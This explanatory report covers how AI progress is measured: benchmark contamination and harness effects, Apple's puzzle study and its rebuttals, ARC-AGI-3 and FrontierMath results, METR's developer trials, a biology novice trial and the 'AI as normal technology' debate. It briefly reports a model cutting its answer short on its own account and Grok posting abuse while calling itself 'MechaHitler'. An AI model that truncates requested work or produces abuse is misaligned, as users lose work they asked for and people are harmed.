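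Sarma and colleagues write that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. They also find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models answer nearly every question correctly. They recommend using new questions every month, generating questions by computer as the test runs, and strictly controlling access to question sets.

Faulty marking can also distort scores. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check models' fixes for 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore fix every bug correctly and still lose about a sixth of the marks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the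 benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

Contamination inflates models' benchmark scores, but errors in the benchmark usually lower them, so such errors aren't by themselves evidence that the models are overrated.

Developers can also tune a system to a particular test. A model usually takes a test through a harness, software that gives it the tasks, records what it has done and sometimes provides tools. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar puzzle game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The first score mostly reflected the skill of the people who built the harness.

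A milder form of tuning is rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves, which the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing". After Astra's launch, Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its announcement. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the settings and scoring are still changing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports both views. Even if Chen is right, a gap of a few points between two companies' models means very little.

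### Apple's puzzle experiment

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics tests for some of these reasons, so they used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. They wanted to know whether "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, can solve problems in a general way. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this working, and did the same with two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also tested the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. There were four puzzles:

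- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers on a line by sliding them or jumping over one of the other colour.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
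- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team ran each model 25 times at every level of difficulty and let Claude and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words). A simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models, or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved almost none. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

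More surprisingly, the models wrote less working as they neared collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same point when the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the instructions, so that the models only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

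Longer tasks also weren't always harder for the models. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If they're right, familiarity also explains part of the success at the Tower of Hanoi.

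### Which criticisms held up

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most damaging point was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures.

Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

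Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which is solvable. They rejected the programming test because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model may just remember one. That objection is fair if the question is how models reason, but a user who only needs the puzzle solved has no reason to forbid a program.

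Output limits explain less of the collapse than Lawsen hoped. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the models' limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. But the first wrong move in an eight-disk attempt typically came around move 40 of 255, and stopping early would not explain that error because it would leave the moves already listed correct.

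Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they moved the same disks back and forth.

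The River Crossing results were very different. When the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, making up to 200 correct moves. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple's River Crossing result therefore came partly from a mistake in the experiment and partly from a weakness of particular models.

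*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens that their answers never reached.

Stronger models still show the same kind of fall. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions and often dropped by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. GPT-5 scored about 72% on the hard problems in *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of puzzles designed to resist contamination. An OpenAI model that anyone can download scored 93% on the easy problems and 59% on the hard ones.

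Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, so they take a sudden drop as a sign that models rely on pattern matching. But they also give a formula for the Tower of Hanoi in which the drop is sudden anyway. Like Ord's half-life model of time horizons, it assumes a constant failure rate:

P(success) ≈ p^(2ⁿ − 1)

Here p is the chance of getting each move right. If p is 99%, the formula gives a 73% chance of solving the puzzle with five disks and an 8% chance with eight. A person who knew the method perfectly but got one move in a hundred wrong, on average, would show the same drop in accuracy.

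Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked this idea out in detail. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until one of them tips the model into a wrong choice. Because these errors aren't independent, the simple formula fits poorly. Their own has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, q. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is:

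a = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

A model that gets 98% on tasks of 100 steps would get 62% at 200 steps and 6% at 800. Going from 100 to 800 steps is equivalent to adding three disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, although some results deviated from it and in one case it failed completely. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models they tested.

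This explanation also accounts for Apple's finding that telling the models the method didn't help. If models fail because they make mistakes while carrying out a method, giving them the method won't prevent those mistakes. But the explanation doesn't account for why the models wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, or why they made mistakes in River Crossing after only four moves.

After a year and a half of argument, the experiment supports the conclusion that models without tools become unreliable at long, exact procedures, even simple ones. The evidence for the broader claim that made it famous, that models face a fundamental barrier to reasoning, is weak. None of these studies tested a model as recent as Astra.

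### Tests meant to resist progress

Some designers try to keep their benchmarks difficult as models improve. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation led by the AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop, designs puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, contains research-level problems. The later ARC-AGI-2 score in the table comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the blogger Alberto.

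| Benchmark | Task | Best score near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual pattern | About 3% (April 2025) | Over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with known answers | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn to play an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

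None of the three stayed difficult for long. In July, when the best general-purpose model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto wrote that the benchmark would saturate by the end of the year if the trend continued.

The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Faulty answers may have held the early scores down, but they can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%.

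FrontierMath also involves a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for much of it and has access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI withholds some for checking. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the answers. Anthropic didn't commission the benchmark, but its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83% in OpenAI's own launch comparison, according to TNW. OpenAI's access is a reason to distrust a small lead for its models, but much less of a reason to doubt that models in general have become good at these problems.

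Solving FrontierMath problems doesn't establish that a model is a good mathematician, because somebody already knows the answer to each one. Todd had expected a large gap between solving such problems and having original ideas. Companies now claim that their models have closed that gap by solving open problems, an ability FrontierMath can't test.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest test of general learning among the three, because a model has to discover the rules and the aim of each game by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. At launch the standard was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and the score for each level was:

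score = (human actions / AI actions)²

On ARC-AGI-3, a model that needs ten times as many actions as the person it is compared with gets 1%, and one that needs fewer gets no extra credit. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

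On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarize long histories.

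OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the official harness at the time threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh each turn. With reasoning retained and long histories summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

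Astra's score depended more on memory than on reasoning effort. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, since every model plays under the same conditions. As TNW points out, the like-for-like rise from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%, but many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The 99.9% score is closer to how customers use the model, and is arguably fairer for comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

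Chollet had already said in July which test setups he accepts, in comments reported by The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to a harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. The Provider Adapter meets those conditions, so by his standard the 99.9% is not a case of tuning to the test. The settings also can't explain the whole result, since Sol used the same features and reached only 38.3%, on easier public games.

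### What OpenAI, ARC Prize and Marcus concluded

OpenAI wrote that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, and presented it as the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in ACS, a computing society's news site, that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

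Gary Marcus, who is known as a sceptic, said that Astra looked like a genuine advance, in a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also felt vindicated, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact, code-like notes about the objects and rules in each game.

Marcus has a point that explicit symbols seem to help. But the hybrids he favours include older, rule-based methods, and in these runs Astra made up the notation itself as it played. If a language model that invents its own symbols supports his view, it's hard to think of a result that would contradict it.

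### Failed predictions and moving goalposts

Several claims about what models can't do now look wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people do. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. In July 2025, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon solve important open problems in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". If even some of the results announced this autumn hold up, Schmidt was much closer to the truth than Marcus.

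In August 2025 Marcus called GPT-5 "just the latest incremental advance" and correctly noted that it scored lower than a rival, Grok 4, on ARC-AGI-2. But within a year OpenAI's models had passed 90% on the same test, so one disappointing launch was a poor guide to later progress.

Other doubts have held up better. In December 2025 Marcus said that language models weren't delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). That claim is about usefulness, so puzzle scores can't refute it. Astra's launch results were also uneven outside OpenAI's chosen tests. TNW reports that its hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the research firm Artificial Analysis was 51%, which is much better than its predecessor's 92% but still a serious fault. Astra did worse than its predecessor on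 banking support, scientific programming and long documents.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester argues that independent critics too often move the goalposts by switching to a harder test. One example is Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI but now prefers ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The bet does at least put the requirements in writing, so people can check them later. Forrester is right that Marcus should say which of the two standards counts.

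ARC Prize has a better defence for moving on to new tests. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it uses each benchmark to find what AI still lacks. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But Chollet said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that fast gains would be real progress towards it, and ARC Prize said the same when the gains came. Moving on to a new test is sound if the designers say in advance what a pass would mean and then accept the result.

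People can also lower the standard for AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI's founding charter described AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Excellent scores on puzzle games and mathematics problems don't meet that standard, whatever they show about learning.

Test designers often keep the problems that current models fail and drop the ones that models solve, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects that selection. The score shows that a weakness exists, but judging by these three benchmarks, it is no evidence that the weakness will last for years.

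## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Benchmarks measure what a model does on its own, mostly on tidier tasks than people face at work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Two of the models top Epoch's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, as Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

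An AI tool that couldn't replace an employee may still help one. To measure how much it helps, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is misleading, because the users may have been faster to begin with, or may save AI for the jobs that suit it. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool or which tasks people may use it on. Apart from the tool, the two groups then differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

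In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 56% faster than those who didn't. But most programmers rarely do this kind of task, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

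### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raised both of those objections in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* and used real work instead. Their METR trial ran from February to June 2025 and recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

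Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

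Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. The researchers measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

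| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been trivial or severe. The raw averages showed a 34% gap, but random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for that.

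On the central figures, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developer thought afterwards that it had taken 80. This error was specific to AI, as the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the real times (about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The developers were also free to work without AI, so any who could tell when it would slow them down could have avoided using it for those tasks. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have knowingly accepted a slower pace, but that can't explain why they believed they had been faster.

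### Explaining the slowdown

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations against screen recordings, interviews and subsets of the data. They found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it where it didn't help;
- they knew their own code so well that AI had little to add;
- the projects were large and complicated, which made AI perform worse;
- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions;
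- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. One of these was lack of practice with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. The slowdown was similar for those who had, though, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With 16 developers and 21 possible explanations, none of these findings is firm, and the researchers call the analysis speculative.

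Two of the five likely causes, long familiarity and huge projects, don't apply to most programming. Becker and colleagues therefore thought that people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI. Larger trials are consistent with this. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) ("AI increased tasks completed by developers by 26%, study says") covers three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at companies. Those with a code-completion assistant finished 26% more tasks, although the estimate is uncertain and the results varied between experiments. Less experienced developers gained most.

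These results don't contradict METR's, because the people, the tools and the measure were all different. Counting finished tasks is also a weaker measure than timing tasks fixed in advance, since a developer can finish more tasks by making each one smaller. (Even real gains in coding may not become finished products: Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found only partial pass-through in non-randomised data from 718 firms.)

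Sceptics welcomed METR's trial as evidence that high benchmark scores weren't translating into real work and that enthusiastic users could be overestimating how much AI helped them. Becker and colleagues partly agreed with the first point, calling the slowdown "some evidence" that AI was less capable in practice than benchmarks suggested. They also had early signs that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a fix but left out documentation and tests. If so, a modest improvement in the models might remove much of the slowdown.

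Safety researchers also used the trial, mostly to discount AI companies' reports about themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic published a survey in which heavy users on its staff reported a median speed-up of two times from Claude Opus 4.5. In a post quoted by the forum user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk, first author of METR's RE-Bench paper, said he suspected that the figure was inflated. This did not reassure him, because he also thought Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

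### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

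By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, even on tasks of their own choosing, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because the coin flip might mean doing them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

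For example, suppose ten tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The true average saving is 22%. If developers keep the three tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. This relies on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, which the first trial gave good reason to doubt. Still, it is much easier to mistake a slight slowdown for a slight speed-up than to mistake 20 hours for two. METR's inference seems reasonable for the tasks with the largest expected savings, but weak for the rest.

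Agents also complicated timing, because developers often started an unrelated job while an agent was working and then found it hard to say how long either had taken.

Some readers nonetheless reported the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR's developer productivity research*, a post on his software blog. In March 2026 a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favour high speed-ups and says the number is not a best guess.

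The safest conclusion is METR's own, that these developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before, by an unknown amount. Taking 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast, and the favourable end of that interval means 1.6 times. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the speed-up for software engineers at a factor of 2 in his forecasting model. That is above the whole interval, but the follow-up can neither confirm nor rule out his figure, because the figure describes later AI and the trial was missing the tasks that might have supported it.

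News outlets kept reporting the older result. On July 24, 2026, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) ("Writing code with AI cuts developers' efficiency by 19%") presented the slowdown to Chinese readers, a year after METR published it and five months after the update. The headline also changes the finding slightly, because developers took 19% longer, which is a drop in efficiency of about 16%.

### Comparing one model with another

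After the follow-up, a commentator for the technology publisher O'Reilly judged that controlled measurement had become nearly impossible, because the most enthusiastic developers would no longer join a group working without AI. METR has since tried a design that doesn't need such a group. Its research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which every participant used AI and was randomly assigned a model. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model extra training) run faster.

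People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This is the most recent trial evidence on the question, and it suggests that newer models can make a large difference to a person's work within months. However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 1.8 can't be converted into a total speed-up. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.2 times as fast as people without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.2 times as fast, but nobody measured the speed-up from Opus 4.6 on this task. The old objection to the Copilot trial, that it used a single set task, also applies here. Running time is easy for a computer to score, and people who pick their own research problems rarely have such a clear target. METR says its notes go through less review than its full research posts.

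Most other evidence about current tools comes from asking people. In May, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The workers put the gain in value at 1.6 to 2.1 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which jobs people take on. For example, someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would have taken a day by hand. That is an eightfold speed-up, but on a chart they would otherwise never have made. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in October, up to 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR dismissed those answers as very weak evidence.

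Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, but the trial doesn't show that people always overestimate it, or by how much in other settings. Subtracting 40 points from every survey result would be no more justified than believing the surveys. The models, the users and the work have all changed since the trial.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Safety researchers also worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. AI systems already beat experts on some written biology tests, but such tests can't show whether a beginner with an AI system would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question.

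The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging success did not know who had used AI.

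The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit, but the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished the sequence, and one or two more successes in either group would have changed the ratio a lot. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

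Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The matching upper limits are a coincidence.) People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers turned to the pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. It therefore deserves less weight than the registered measure. The researchers concluded that AI helped modestly but didn't substantially raise the number of people who completed the work.

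A sceptic can fairly use this trial against anyone who infers real-world danger from written biology tests alone. It's much weaker evidence that AI gives novices no help, since a doubling of their success rate would also fit the data. The result also differs from the programming trials, where the less experienced gained most. These novices had to choose materials and work with their hands, and the AI often gave them wrong technical details that they couldn't spot.

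Participants' opinions shifted unexpectedly between the second and eighth weeks. Those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's developers, by contrast, still overestimated how much AI helped them after months of using it. One likely reason is that a failed experiment is obvious, whereas a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

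Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models than those used in the trial by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. A trial with 600 participants could give a much clearer answer, but it would take longer to organise, and its models would probably be even more outdated by publication.

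## AI in the economy and the argument for slow change

A tool that makes one person faster changes the economy only when many people use it and organisations rearrange their work around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is likely to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

### From invention to diffusion

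Narayanan and Kapoor start from diffusion theory, the study of how new technologies spread. They define invention as developing new methods, such as large language models, and innovation as developing products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

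Narayanan later presented the argument at a World Bank conference. His slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example, a measure and a speed limit for each stage, and divide a product's spread into early adoption and adaptation.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
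| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of people using the product | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Most short timelines are based on benchmarks, which measure only the first stage, AI capability. Forecasts about jobs or output concern the last stage, and a delay at any stage in between can make the economic effects arrive years after the capability.

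Narayanan and Kapoor think invention has limits of its own. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the past ten years despite its known weaknesses. But Narayanan and Kapoor say the case for slow change would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

More general models have made product development nearly unnecessary for some products, such as translation apps, which now take little effort to build. But a social media company still has roughly a million lines of ordinary code around its recommendation model.

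### Safety rules and slow feedback

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most of them relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which they will be used.

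Their main example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already identified.

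Regulators enforce some of this caution, for example through US rules on medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to continue this and to add rules as new dangerous uses appear. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, and it could prove wrong if governments ignore their advice.

Slow feedback also limits the pace of change. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took over two decades because developers couldn't expand testing much in each round without endangering people.

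Office work has a similar problem. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and firms may not want to share what is written down with an AI company. The loop may then have to run separately in each industry, or even each organisation. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and the authors doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

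### Why decades

The estimate of decades comes mostly from history. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David, who studied the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely showed up in productivity statistics. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms had to discover all this by experiment.

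Past technologies also left people with work to do. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to others, so automating everything people do today wouldn't necessarily make their labour worthless. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show demand for radiologists projected to grow for decades. He can't name a specific ability that explains why radiologists are still needed, and suggests jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

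Earlier technologies are a small sample, though, and what delayed them may not delay AI. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, while anyone with a browser can use a language model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". That objection is sound, since a slow change can still have unprecedented effects, but it gives no reason to expect the change sooner.

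### The authors' later clarifications

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their essay, AI as Normal Technology, and published a guide to the essay. Interest in it had surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, but they thought that people who saw the launch as support for their view had misunderstood it. They predict slow impacts even if capabilities advance rapidly, so their prediction doesn't depend on whether a new model is weak or a breakthrough.

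This makes their view robust but hard to test. Asked by members of the AI Futures Project what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They said that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

The guide also introduced the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

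Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the economy in a May 2026 post, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them about jobs, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that had looked vulnerable, but he disagreed with them about danger. In reply, they separated the two arguments and acknowledged that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They propose stronger defences against misuse and do not claim that misuse will be slow to arrive.

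### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the pair studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. That July, Elon Musk's social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. After a brief shutdown, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

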